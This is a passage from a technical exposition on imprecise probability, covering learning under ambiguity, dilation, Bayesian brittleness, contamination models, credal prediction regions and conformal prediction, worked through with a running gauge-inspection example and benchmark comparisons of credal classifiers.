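With enough draws, a bet on the unknown urn becomes as attractive as a bet on the known one, but a bet on the changing urn never does. An ordinary Bayesian model, with a single prior and a single likelihood, cannot reproduce this pattern because it does not allow a preference for known odds.

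In the model, θ represents what stays constant, and a set of likelihoods represents what may change. A theory of the past consists of a prior for θ and a sequence of likelihoods, one for each observation. Epstein and Schneider apply the same kind of threshold α as before, but to whole theories, and retest all of them after every observation. For the next observation, they allow every likelihood in the set, whatever the past observations were.

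For the gauge with α = 0.5, the best theory of the first four readings uses law 1 for the highs and law 3 for the low, and the readings have probability 0.104 under it. Under the theory that yields the lower bound on the probability of a good batch, they have probability 0.072. This is 0.69 times as much, so that theory passes. The probability of a good batch, exactly 0.5 before the data, now ranges from 0.302 to 0.981. After 40 readings, the data are less than a thousandth as probable under the theory that yields the lower bound as under the best one, so it fails. Under every surviving theory, the probability of a good batch is above 0.998. The chance that the next reading is high still ranges from 0.60 to 0.80, because any law may govern it.

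Epstein and Schneider plot the same widening and narrowing for the changing urn. With α = 0.1, the probability of a black coin ball is between 0.4 and 0.8 after five draws, three of them black. With α = 0.001, the interval is wider after 20 draws than after five, and narrows only with larger samples. A white ball after a run of black ones widens the interval again for a while.

They prove that the narrowing holds in general if the observed frequencies settle down, one value of θ explains the data better than the others when each outcome gets its most favourable likelihood, and no prior gives that value a positive but negligible weight. All the retained posteriors then converge on that value. The size of α, if positive, affects only the speed of convergence. For the gauge, the limit is a good batch if more than 59.6% of readings are high, so the inspector eventually identifies the right state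 under every sequence of laws on the list. But under law 3 a good batch exceeds that threshold by less than half a percentage point, so the inspector would need nearly 500 readings before the best theory with a good batch became ten times as probable as the best theory with a bad one.

An application to stock returns separates the two kinds of doubt in one formula. The investor believes that each month's mean return is θ + λ, where θ is constant and λ can move anywhere between −c and c. After t months with average return r and standard deviation σ, the investor's range for next month's mean return is

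r ± (c + σ√(−2 log α) / √t).

The second term in the brackets shrinks as data accumulate, but the first, c, remains. Epstein and Schneider call this end state time-invariant ambiguity. A weakness of the approach is that the investor chooses c beforehand, and no sample can correct it.

### The missing foundation

Bayesians can justify a single likelihood with a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone thinks that reordering any finite set of outcomes from an unlimited sequence doesn't change the probability of those outcomes. This person's beliefs are then an average, weighted by the prior, of laws under which the outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Epstein and Schneider concede that they have no counterpart of this theorem for sets of likelihoods, and defend their model as a plausible description of how a careful person would think.

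*De Finetti meets Ellsberg* (Epstein and Seo, 2014) describes later work that supplies much of what was missing. In that work, the unknown parameter is a set of probability laws, which for a yes-or-no outcome is an interval of probabilities. The person has one or more priors over intervals and allows each observation to follow any probability inside the true interval. The order of the observations still doesn't matter. With a single prior, the person can work out the prior's values from bets. The prior probability that the interval's lower end is at least a should equal the sure payment worth as much as a bet that the long-run frequency never settles below a.

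Updating is harder. Epstein and Seo report a theorem that someone who worries that observations may follow different laws has to give up one of three attractive properties:

- treating all orders of the observations alike;
- ignoring outcomes that can no longer happen;
- never regretting a plan made before the data came in.

If the person insists on all three, their preferences leave no room for sets of likelihoods, at least in the form the model uses. Epstein and Schneider gave up the first, which makes sense when observations arrive in sequence. Classical statistics drops the second because it evaluates a method over all the samples that could have occurred. Epstein and Seo weaken the third, requiring consistency only when the person learns once and then bets on later outcomes. Their updating rule picks one weighting of the probabilities inside each interval, uses it to compute a likelihood,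 and applies Bayes' rule to the intervals. The person learns which intervals are credible but nothing about where inside them the next observation's probability lies. If two intervals overlap and the observed frequency lies in both, even an infinite sample may not distinguish them.

### Dilation

A varying likelihood can widen an interval after a particular sample. Sometimes an interval widens whatever the observation, which is called dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines dilation for a closed convex set of distributions and a list of possible observations. An event dilates if its probability interval after each possible observation contains its interval before the observation.

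An inspector tests batches with a gauge whose wires may be crossed. If the wiring is right, the gauge reads high with probability 0.8 on a good batch and 0.2 on a bad one. If the wires are crossed, these probabilities swap. Before any reading, the probability of a good batch is exactly 0.5. After a high reading, it is 0.8 with the right wiring and 0.2 with crossed wires, so the interval is 0.2 to 0.8. After a low reading, the two values swap and the interval is the same. The inspector therefore knows in advance that either reading will replace a precise probability with this interval.

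The coin example in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) is more extreme. One coin is fair and the other has an unknown chance p of heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability that the two tosses match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 for every p. After we see the fair coin land heads, the other coin must also land heads to match. The probability of a match is then p, so the interval is 0 to 1. If we see tails instead, the probability is 1 − p and the interval is also 0 to 1.

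Under the original three laws, a single reading does not cause dilation. A high reading moves the probability of a good batch to between 0.545 and 0.800, and a low one moves it to between 0.200 and 0.444. The difference follows from a theorem restated in *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013), that an observation can dilate an event only if the set contains a distribution under which the two are independent. The crossed-wires set contains such a distribution, the even mixture of the two wirings. The original set does not, because all three laws, and all their averages, make a high reading more likely from a good batch. Work on when dilation happens goes back to *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993), which also characterised the neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution that are immune to it. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) showed that in certain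 robust Bayesian models dilation also appears as the sample grows without limit.

Researchers disagree about whether dilation is a defect. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* argues that it is, because new information should not make someone less precise, and proposes adding a layer of confidence on top of the credal set to remove its effect. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a final decision. For example, an inspector is offered a bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the batch is good. Before looking at the doubtful gauge, the inspector would take the bet, because the probability of a good batch is 0.5. After either reading, the worst-case probability is 0.2, so a cautious inspector would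 decline. This inspector would therefore pay up to 0.05 to avoid seeing the reading.

The defence is that the wide interval, 0.2 to 0.8, is accurate because a reading from a gauge that may be wired backwards has no known meaning. The defence seems right about the interval, but it doesn't justify the decision. Taking the bet whatever the gauge reads gains 0.05 on average under either wiring, and the inspector loses that gain only by reassessing the worst case after the reading.

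Other updating rules avoid dilation but have their own problems. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as a reason to explore rules that can narrow an interval whatever the observation is. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* finds that narrowing as puzzling as dilation, since it is "as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". In *Rejoinder* (2021), a reply to comments on that article, Gong and Meng accept that applying Bayes' rule to every member of the set is the only rule that never exposes its user to a sure loss, but they object that it cannot move its user out of total ignorance. If the probability of a good batch starts out anywhere from 0 to 1, it stays that way after any number of readings, because priors of 0 and 1 never change. The commentator Wheeler held that coherence must be preserved, and Gong and Meng answered that putting coherence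 first is itself a choice. Liu and Martin, also commentators, asked for a guarantee of reliability across repeated samples, and Gong and Meng answered that this requirement can also leave total ignorance as its only solution.

### Brittleness

Continuous data allow a much more severe loss of precision. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) begins with an example in which small errors in the model cause only a small error in the answer. A bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 1/(1 + 101 × 2⁻¹⁰), or 0.91. If the "fair" coins actually land heads only 49% of the time, the correct probability is 0.925. An analyst who doesn't know this and also miscounts the coins as 100 gets 0.912.

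Trouble arises when each possible observation has very little probability. Suppose a model gives measurements a normal distribution with variance 1, and the analyst records them to three decimal places. No recorded value then has a probability above 0.0004. The analyst could change the model so that one particular value never occurs, and spread its probability over the others. No event's probability would change by more than 0.0004, which is too little to detect in an ordinary sample. But if the analyst makes this change for every parameter value except those near 5, and the deleted value is one that was observed, only parameter values near 5 remain possible. A larger sample does not prevent this, because a sample has probability zero if any measurement in it does.

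Owhadi and colleagues give a smoother version. The data are a single observation of 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the parameter has a uniform prior. Under the original model, the posterior mean is 1/2. The altered model multiplies the density by one billionth in a narrow interval around 1/2, except where the parameter exceeds 0.999. This moves the posterior mean close to 1, and a similar alteration moves it close to 0.

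Their theorem applies however small a change to the model the analyst tolerates, if the analyst measures the change by the largest difference in the probability of any event. Once the data are recorded finely enough, the models within that tolerance give posterior answers that cover the whole range the prior allowed. This holds for every sample of any size. They call this an extreme case of dilation.

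One objection is that nobody would propose a model with a hole exactly where the data fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst member of a set always depends on the data in a robust Bayesian analysis, so the objection would rule out the whole field. Their reply goes too far, because an analyst can reasonably exclude a distribution with an unexplained hole and still keep a set of smooth alternatives, such as the normal, Laplace and Student t.

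The statistician Christian Hennig suggested a restriction of this kind when Owhadi and Scovel posted an update under the same title, asking whether requiring smooth or single-peaked densities would prevent the sudden drops. Owhadi and Scovel replied that their newer results, on how the posterior varies across repeated samples, have a different cause, which is that a small change to the prior near the true law can determine whether the posterior converges to it. Another reader, David Rohde, proposed dividing the scale into a few intervals. They agreed that a coarse enough division restores robustness, though the posterior may then no longer converge fully on the truth.

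Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, traces the disagreement to how analysts measure the distance between likelihoods. Brittleness appears when they compare two models across all possible data, which barely constrains the probability of the observed data. Sprungk instead compares the likelihoods at the observed data and averages the difference over the prior. The posterior probability of any event then changes by at most that average difference divided by the marginal likelihood. For law 2 after four readings, the marginal likelihood is 0.0707, so an average error of 0.001 in the likelihood moves the posterior by at most 0.014. This bound weakens as data accumulate because the marginal likelihood shrinks. After 40 readings it is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, so the error in the likelihood must be correspondingly small for the bound to be useful.

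### Errors in the whole sample and errors in each reading

The effect of a permitted error depends on whether it applies to the whole sample or to each observation. Owhadi and colleagues give an example in which the prior allows even odds on a claim, and the analyst limits how far any law's probability for the data may differ from a reference value. If the limit is a factor of 2 for the whole sample, one law can give the data twice the reference probability and another can give half. The data can then favour the claim by at most 4 to 1, so its posterior probability is at most 0.8 at any sample size. If the limit is a factor of 1.05 for each observation, the odds can reach 1.05²ⁿ to 1 after n observations. The upper bound on the posterior probability is then 0.73 after ten observations and above 0.9999 after a hundred.

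Contamination of 5% is ambiguous in the same way. If each reading has a 5% chance of being bad, the probability that 100 readings are all clean is only 0.006. A 5% chance that any of the 100 readings is bad corresponds to about one bad reading in 2,000. The next table gives the probability of a good batch under three ways of applying 5% contamination to law 2.

| | After 3 highs in 4 | After 30 highs in 40 |
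|---|---|---|
| Each reading, any contaminant | 0.630 to 0.797 | 0.995 to 1.000 |
| Whole sample, any contaminant | 0.531 to 0.802 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
| Whole sample, contaminant is law 1 or law 3 | 0.720 to 0.737 | above 0.999 |

An unrestricted contaminant of the whole sample makes the analysis useless because it can put all its probability on the exact run of 40 readings that occurred. Even with a weight of 5%, such a contaminant far outweighs law 2, which gives this run a probability of about one in 7.5 billion if the batch is good. Restricting the contaminant to the other laws on the list is the same as giving law 2 a prior weight of at least 0.95.

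Contamination of each reading does much less harm here, even though it compounds in the same way as the factor of 1.05, because the evidence from the gauge readings compounds too. With 5% contamination, each set of three high readings and one low reading still multiplies the odds on a good batch by at least 1.70. This minimum factor falls to 1 at about 11% contamination. Above that, more readings in the same proportion push the lower bound on the odds towards zero.

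### Deciding which assumption fits

The source of the doubt is the best guide to whether the likelihood may change. If the inspector doesn't know which of three gauge models the factory bought, the same law produced all the readings, but if the doubt is about operators who hold the probe differently, the law may change from one reading to the next. Many problems contain both kinds of doubt. In an example from Epstein and Seo, a government predicts which airlines will serve each of many routes. The costs and profits that drive the airlines' choices follow the same rules on every route, and the government can learn those rules. But on some routes more than one outcome is stable, and the government has no theory of which one will occur, so it has no reason to expect the same selection on every route.

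A choice between bets can show whether someone thinks the law may change between readings. Epstein and Seo use urns, but the gauge works as well. Suppose the batch is known to be good, and a contract pays 0.5 if the first reading is high and another 0.5 if the second is low. If both readings follow the same law, the two chances add up to one, so the contract is worth 0.5 whichever law it is. If the law may change, the worst case is law 3 for the first reading and law 1 for the second, and the contract is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Someone who would swap the contract for a sure 0.45 is worried that the readings may follow different laws.

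The data can only partly show whether the law changes. The inspector can compare the frequency of highs across days or operators, and a large difference is evidence of change. A steady frequency is weaker evidence of a fixed law. Epstein and Schneider note that many processes with changing laws cannot be distinguished from a fixed one with any finite sample. Some of these processes are harmless. For example, a gauge may switch at random between laws, in constant proportions and independently of the batch and of earlier readings. The inspector can then add the averaged laws to the list and still assume a fixed law. For three highs in four readings, the bounds on the probability of a good batch stay at 0.580 and 0.941.

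The inspector can also make an assumption between these two, that a law lasts for at least a given number of readings. Suppose the 40 readings came from ten shifts of four, each with three highs and a low, and the law could change between shifts but not within one. Law 3 then gives the smallest factor for a shift, 1.2³ × 0.8 = 1.38, and ten shifts give odds of at least 25 to 1. The lower bound is 0.962, the same as for a fixed law, compared with 0.0002 for a law that could change with every reading. If the shifts had been uneven, half with four highs and half with two, the lower bound would be 0.91. The inspector can therefore get a high lower bound by assuming only that the gauge holds steady for a few readings at a time.

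## Building prediction regions and setting their width

Someone planning for the next outcome often wants a list of outcomes to prepare for, not a set of distributions. With one distribution, a 95% prediction region is the smallest set of outcomes with probability at least 0.95. With a predictive credal set, the region is the smallest set of outcomes whose lower probability is at least 1 − α, so every distribution in the credal set assigns it a probability of at least 1 − α. Here α is the accepted chance of a miss, not a threshold for dropping likelihoods. Statisticians call this region an imprecise highest density region.

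### The smallest region and the union

Suppose the inspector has seen three highs and a low, will take ten more readings from the same batch, and wants an 80% region for the number of highs among those ten. Under each law, this number has one binomial distribution if the batch is good and another if it is bad. The inspector averages the two distributions, weighting them by that law's posterior probabilities that the batch is good or bad.

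| | The law's own 80% region | Probability of 4 to 9 highs | Probability of 4 to 10 highs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 7 to 10 | 0.846 | 0.947 |
| Law 2 | 4 to 9 | 0.868 | 0.888 |
| Law 3 | 4 to 8 | 0.892 | 0.896 |

The usual shortcut, which credal Bayesian deep learning also takes, is to use the union of the laws' own regions, here 4 to 10. The union is always valid because it contains each law's own region, so it has probability at least 0.8 under each law and under every average of the laws. But the region from 4 to 9 is smaller, and its lower probability is still above 0.8. Under law 1, the probability of the values 4 to 6 makes up for the loss of the value 10. A region of five values is too small, because any five values have probability at most 0.78 under law 2.

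With continuous outcomes, too, the union of the separate prediction regions can be larger than necessary. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, the 95% intervals are −1.96 to 1.96 and −0.96 to 2.96. Their union has length 4.92 and probability 0.973 under each distribution, more than the required 0.95. The interval from −1.68 to 2.68 has length 4.36 and probability 0.95 under each. In general, the smallest region contains the points where a weighted sum of the densities exceeds a cutoff. The analyst adjusts the weights until the region has probability at least 1 − α under every distribution.

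The union of the models' own prediction regions can be much larger than necessary when there are few outcomes. For the gauge that reads high, middle or low, the three fitted models give these readings probabilities P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), Q = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and R = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). At 50%, their own regions are "high", "middle" and "low", so the union excludes nothing. But "high or low" has probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, so it reaches 50% under every model. The union is little larger than necessary when one model's region contains the others, or when the models' distributions hardly overlap. It also avoids a joint search for the smallest region that works for every model, which is hard when there are many outcomes.

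A 95% region computed from the average of the plausible distributions can have less than 95% probability under some of them. For example, the equal-weight average of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3 has a 95% region of ±4.93. This region has probability nearly 1 under the narrower distribution but only 0.90 under the wider one. The smallest region with a lower probability of 0.95, meaning at least 0.95 under both distributions, is ±5.88.

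### When the guarantee holds

The lower probability is guaranteed to bound the chance that the region contains the next outcome only if the true law is in the set. If the set contains the normal laws with means 0 and 1 but the true mean is 3, the interval from −1.68 to 2.68 contains the next outcome 37% of the time. The bound can still hold when the true law is outside the set. The normal law with mean 0.5 is not an average of the other two, but the interval contains 97% of its probability.

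The members of a predictive credal set are also fitted distributions, which average over whatever the analyst doesn't know. Suppose the gauge follows law 1 and the inspector has a bad batch that gave three high readings out of four. The chance that ten more readings contain 4 to 9 highs is then only 12%, because a bad batch under law 1 usually gives about two. The 80% is an average over many batches, and it holds if half of all batches are good, as the prior assumes, and if one of the three laws governs the gauge.

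### A normal interval widened for contamination

For a contamination set around one predictive distribution, the smallest region has a simple form. The lower probability of a region A is (1 − η)P₀(A), where P₀ is the baseline and η is the weight on an arbitrary law. The analyst therefore needs

P₀(A) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 − η),

and takes the baseline's own region at this higher level. With a normal baseline and α = 0.05, the interval has these half-widths:

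| η | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, in standard deviations | 1.96 | 2.05 | 2.16 | 2.31 | 2.56 | 2.79 | infinite |

A 95% interval cannot tolerate 5% arbitrary contamination, since the contaminant could put all of its 5% outside any bounded interval.

Caprio and colleagues use this adjusted interval for random-features regression. A random-features model passes each input through a large number of fixed random functions and fits only the weights on their outputs. With a normal prior and normal errors, its predictive distribution is normal, so the adjusted interval takes no extra computation. However, they contaminate the prior and the likelihood, not the predictive distribution. They prove that the adjusted interval is no longer than the smallest region for their contaminated model, so it may be too short.

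The proof also shows by how much. If only the likelihood is contaminated, the lower predictive density is (1 − η) times the normal density, times a further factor

(1 − η)m / [(1 − η)m + ηd],

where m is the baseline's marginal likelihood for the training data and d is the contaminant's density at those data. The adjusted interval is accurate if this factor is close to 1, which requires ηd to be negligible beside m. But the typical density of 100 independent standard normal measurements is around 10⁻⁶². A contaminant that spreads its probability evenly over a cube of side 1 around the data has density 1 there. The factor is then practically zero, and no bounded interval reaches a lower probability of 0.95. The adjusted interval therefore suits an analyst who doubts the next observation more than one who doubts the whole training sample.

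Caprio and colleagues advise plotting the results over a grid of η values, or using labelled data held back from the fit to choose one value. In the second case, the analyst takes the smallest η on the grid at which the share of held-out outcomes inside the intervals reaches 1 − α. If several values pass, the analyst can choose between them by average width or a scoring rule for intervals.

A value of η chosen in this way sets the width and does not estimate the share of outliers. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the analyst fits a normal distribution with the same variance. The nominal 99% interval then contains 97.9% of outcomes. With a very large held-out sample, the rule gives η = 0.0093, which widens the interval enough to contain 99% of outcomes. These data have no added outliers, so η only compensates for the normal distribution's thin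 tails.

The study gives no evidence on how often the intervals contain the outcome. Its simulations measure test error and predictive variance as the number of random features grows. The error peaks where there are as many features as observations, and adding outliers to the labels raises the peak without moving it. The variance bands also depend on k, the number of standard deviations on either side at which the analyst cuts off the predictive distribution. At η = 0.1, the upper edge of the band is 1.17 times the baseline variance for k = 3 and 1.73 times for k = 5. The cutoff is necessary because the largest variance is infinite without it.

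### Measuring how far the members disagree

A region shows what to prepare for, but two credal sets can give the same region and differ greatly in size. Analysts therefore also report the spread of the set as a single number. For the hull of P, Q and R, the common measures are:

- **The entropy range**, the largest entropy in the set minus the smallest. The largest is 1.585 bits, at the uniform distribution, which lies inside the hull. The smallest is 1.295 bits, at P. The range is 0.29 bits.
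- **The largest probability gap**, the biggest difference between an event's upper and lower probability. It is 0.5, for a low reading, which has a probability of 0.1 under P and 0.6 under R.
- **The generalised Hartley measure**, which works out how much probability the set assigns to groups of outcomes without dividing it within the group, and weights each group by the logarithm of its size. It is 0.62 bits.

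The entropy range depends on where the set lies as well as its size. If the probability of a high reading is between 0 and 0.1, the range is 0.47 bits. If it is between 0.3 and 0.7, the range is 0.12 bits, although the interval is four times as wide. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* that the range has no clear meaning of its own because it is a difference between two entropies.

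The largest probability gap doesn't have this fault, and the analyst can find the gap by comparing the vertices in pairs. But it depends only on the two vertices furthest apart, so removing Q from the list leaves it at 0.5. It also doesn't reflect where the probabilities lie. An interval from 0 to 0.1 and one from 0.45 to 0.55 have the same gap, but only the second leaves open which outcome is more likely. González-García and colleagues warn that one badly calibrated model in an ensemble can distort measures that use the extreme points.

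They compared the measures on 64 data sets by having a classifier withhold its least certain predictions. With a good measure, accuracy on the remaining predictions rises as the classifier withholds more. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against predictions withheld, as a percentage, and the computing time for the 59 data sets with at most ten classes.

| | Area under the curve | Time in seconds |
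|---|---|---|
| Largest probability gap (halved) | 86.8 | 0.004 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 87.1 | 8.7 |
| Entropy range | 79.5 | 9.3 |
| Smallest entropy in the set | 89.2 | 0.001 |

The gap and the Hartley measure perform about equally well, but the Hartley measure becomes impractical with many classes because the computation it needs grows like 3^K for K classes. The smallest entropy had the best score in the table, although it does not measure spread. This result is plausible when the test data resemble the training data, because most errors then come from outcomes that are hard to predict under every model.

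None of these measures can show that a set is in the wrong place, which can happen when all its members share a false assumption.

### Coverage against size in experiments

To test whether a credal set contains the truth, a researcher needs to know the true distribution. Some data sets provide an approximation because many people labelled each item. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, used three of them:

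- ChaosNLI, where 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- CIFAR-10, the small photographs in ten classes, with about 51 human labels for each test image.
- QualityMRI, 310 medical scans that radiologists rated for image quality.

Coverage is the share of test items for which the credal set contains the annotators' distribution. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the classes' probability intervals, so smaller sets score higher.

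Their method drops neural networks the way the inspector dropped gauge laws, using a threshold on each network's training likelihood relative to the best network's. Ordinary training would produce 20 networks that all cluster near the best fit, so the method stops training them at different relative likelihoods, spread between the threshold and 1. It also starts each network predicting one class with near certainty, cycling through the classes, so that the set of predictions begins wide and shrinks during training.

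One comparison was the credal wrapper from *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025), which works on an existing ensemble or Bayesian network. It takes the smallest and largest probability that any member gives each class and keeps every distribution within those bounds. To pick a single distribution, it can move the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper bound for every class, which gives (0.37, 0.33, 0.31) for P, Q and R. Wang and colleagues report that it detects unfamiliar images better than the original ensembles and Bayesian networks, and gives better-calibrated probabilities on corrupted images.

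The table gives coverage, then efficiency, from the comparison by Löhr and colleagues.

| | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10 | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, threshold 0.2 | 0.85, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.26 |
| Relative likelihood, threshold 0.8 | 0.41, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.61, 0.42 |
| Relative likelihood, threshold 1 | 0.25, 0.76 | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.53 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.45, 0.61 | 0.45, 0.96 | 0.36, 0.61 |
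| Convex hull of an ordinary ensemble | 0.30, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.96 | 0.33, 0.61 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.20, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.18 |

On every data set, the relative-likelihood method is better than the wrapper on one of the two criteria and worse on the other. Its advantage is that the user can choose the balance between them, while the wrapper gives one fixed set. The credal Bayesian networks did worse than the relative-likelihood method on both criteria on the first two data sets, and their coverage on the third varied widely between runs. They were reimplemented with varied priors and one likelihood, so their results don't test a set of likelihoods.

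The convex hull of an ensemble has the same probability intervals as the wrapper's set but lower coverage, because it excludes distributions that satisfy every interval but are not weighted averages of the members. On CIFAR-10 its coverage is zero. The efficiency score doesn't reflect the difference in size because it depends only on the intervals. With two classes, as in QualityMRI, the two sets are identical, and the small difference between them in the table is noise.

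In practice, the threshold seems to apply to the average likelihood per image, not to the likelihood of the whole sample as its definition implies. With the threshold at 0.2, one of the networks kept for CIFAR-10 classified only 49% of the test images correctly, against 94% for the best. A network that misclassifies half of the 50,000 training images gives the correct label of each of those images a probability of at most 1/2, which lowers the likelihood of the whole sample by a factor of at least e^17,000. If the threshold does apply to the average, a network can stay in the set even when the data as a whole count overwhelmingly against it.

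Higher coverage also made the sets worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs, because sets that are already wide for familiar images have little room to widen for unfamiliar ones. Löhr and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers and measured how often an unfamiliar image had a larger entropy range than a familiar one. The rate was 95% at a threshold of 1, where coverage was lowest, and 58% at a threshold of 0.2. The wrapper reached 96%.

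Training 20 networks takes too much compute for very large models. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, use a single trained network instead. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. They add a constant t to one class's score for every training example, which raises or lowers that class's probability. They then find the smallest and largest t that keep the training likelihood above the threshold. Adding these two values to the class's score for a new input gives its lower and upper probability. Each class requires solving two one-dimensional convex problems, one for each value of t.

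For example, if a model gives every case a probability of 0.7 for one of two classes, and 70 of 100 training cases belong to that class, a threshold of 0.8 lets the probability range from 0.669 to 0.730. With 10,000 cases in the same proportion, the range narrows to 0.697 to 0.703. The interval reflects uncertainty within one model, so it shrinks as data accumulate, even if the model is wrong.

On CIFAR-10, decalibration beat the wrapper. It also beat the relative-likelihood method at high coverage and was similar to it at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, it matched the best competitor at high and low coverage. Decalibration took 36 minutes to train, compared with 3.5 hours for ten relative-likelihood networks and 5.9 hours for the wrapper's ten. It was weaker at detecting unfamiliar images. On house-number images, it reached 89% at a threshold of 1 but did worse than chance at 0.6.

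Because the method needs only the class scores, Hofman and colleagues could apply it to large pretrained models. One was TabPFN, a model for tabular data. No true distributions were available for this test, so they trained a random forest, treated its predictions as the truth and drew new labels from them. Coverage therefore measures agreement with a fairly simple artificial distribution, which is an easier target than real data. They also tried four models that match images with text. One, BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical material, misclassified a melanoma with narrow intervals, while the general-purpose CLIP classified it correctly with wider ones.

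Coverage of the true distribution gives only a weak guarantee about outcomes. If a set contains the true distribution in a share c of cases, its 1 − α region contains the outcome in at least a share c(1 − α) of cases. For the wrapper on CIFAR-10, c is 0.45, so a 95% region is guaranteed to contain the outcome in only 0.45 × 0.95 = 43% of cases. The actual coverage may be much higher, because a region can contain the outcome even when the set misses the true distribution.

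### Scoring answers that name several outcomes

One method can have better coverage while another is more efficient, so a user who has to choose between them may want a single score. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, derive one from a set of assumptions. Its objective part gives an answer that names k outcomes a score of 1/k if the right one is among them and 0 otherwise. Its other part reflects the user's dislike of variable results.

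Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. Guessing one of them scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while naming both always scores 0.5. The averages are equal, so someone who cares only about the average is indifferent, but someone who dislikes variation prefers to name both. The second part of the score accounts for this preference by raising the 0.5 to a higher value, such as 0.65 or 0.8, the two values Corani and Mignatti used for the marmots.

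For the next gauge reading, guessing "high" has an expected score of 0.765 under law 1, 0.618 under law 2 and 0.558 under law 3. If the inspector values the answer "high or low" at 0.5, the guess is better under all three laws. At 0.65, the guess is better only under law 1, and at 0.8, "high or low" is better under all three. The ranking of a cautious method and a bold one can therefore depend on a value that only the user can supply. A user who will make many predictions also has less reason to accept a lower expected score for steadier results, because the average score of guesses with an even chance of being right has a standard deviation of 0.16 over ten guesses but 0.016 over 1,000.

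It is harder to score an interval of probabilities than a list of outcomes. For a single probability p, a common penalty is the squared distance between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a high reading and 0 for a low one. An honest forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Now suppose the honest forecast is an interval from 0.3 to 0.7. There are three obvious ways to extend the penalty:

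- Scoring the worst value in the interval gives a penalty of 0.49 whatever happens. Stating exactly 0.5 would give 0.25, so the forecaster does better by hiding the imprecision.
- Scoring the best value gives 0.09. Stating "between 0 and 1" would give 0, so the forecaster does better by saying nothing.
- Scoring the midpoint gives 0.25 for the interval, for 0.5 and for "between 0 and 1", so there is no reason to prefer any of them.

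Adding a penalty for width avoids these extremes, but someone has to decide how heavily to weigh a unit of width against a unit of error.

### Conformal prediction

Every region so far depends on the models in the set. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about outcomes without a correct model, using labelled data that played no part in the fit. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, describe the split version:

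1. Fit any model on one part of the data and choose a score that measures how badly an outcome agrees with the model's prediction.
2. Compute the score for each of n other examples, the calibration data.
3. For a new case, compute the score of each candidate outcome and its p-value, (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large)/(n + 1).
4. Keep the outcomes whose p-value is above α.

Suppose the inspector has records of nine earlier batches, each with four readings and then ten more. For each batch, the inspector uses law 2 to predict the number of highs in the ten, and the score is the distance between the predicted and actual numbers. The nine scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 2.9 and 4.0. For the new batch, law 2 predicts 6.18. A count of 9 would have a score of 2.82. Two of the nine scores are at least that large, so its p-value is (2 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 3/10, and it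 stays in the 80% region. A count of 10 would have a score of 3.82 and a p-value of 2/10, so it is excluded. The region is 4 to 9.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new batch is like the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It falls outside the region only when it takes one of the top two places, which happens 20% of the time. This coverage holds even if law 2 is wrong, though a poor model gives large scores and wide regions. With nine calibration examples, no p-value can be below 0.1, so a 95% region would exclude nothing. The inspector would need at least 19 examples for a useful 95% region.

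The new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, as do batches that all share one unknown gauge law. Exchangeability fails if the gauge drifts over time, the new case comes from a new supplier, or someone selected the new case because it looked unusual. The analyst must also fix the model and the score without looking at the calibration outcomes.

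When exchangeability fails, the coverage of a conformal interval can fall without warning. With normal errors and a large calibration sample, the 95% conformal interval is ±1.96 standard deviations. If the mean later moves by one standard deviation, the interval contains only 83% of outcomes. The credal region for means 0 and 1 still covers 95%, because the analyst allowed for the shift. Conformal calibration does better if the errors have heavier tails than either distribution in the credal set, because it adjusts to those tails and the credal region doesn't.

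The coverage is also an average over cases. If good and bad batches are equally common, an 80% region could contain the outcome for 95% of the good batches and 65% of the bad ones. Chau and colleagues state that the guarantee does not generally hold for each input separately.

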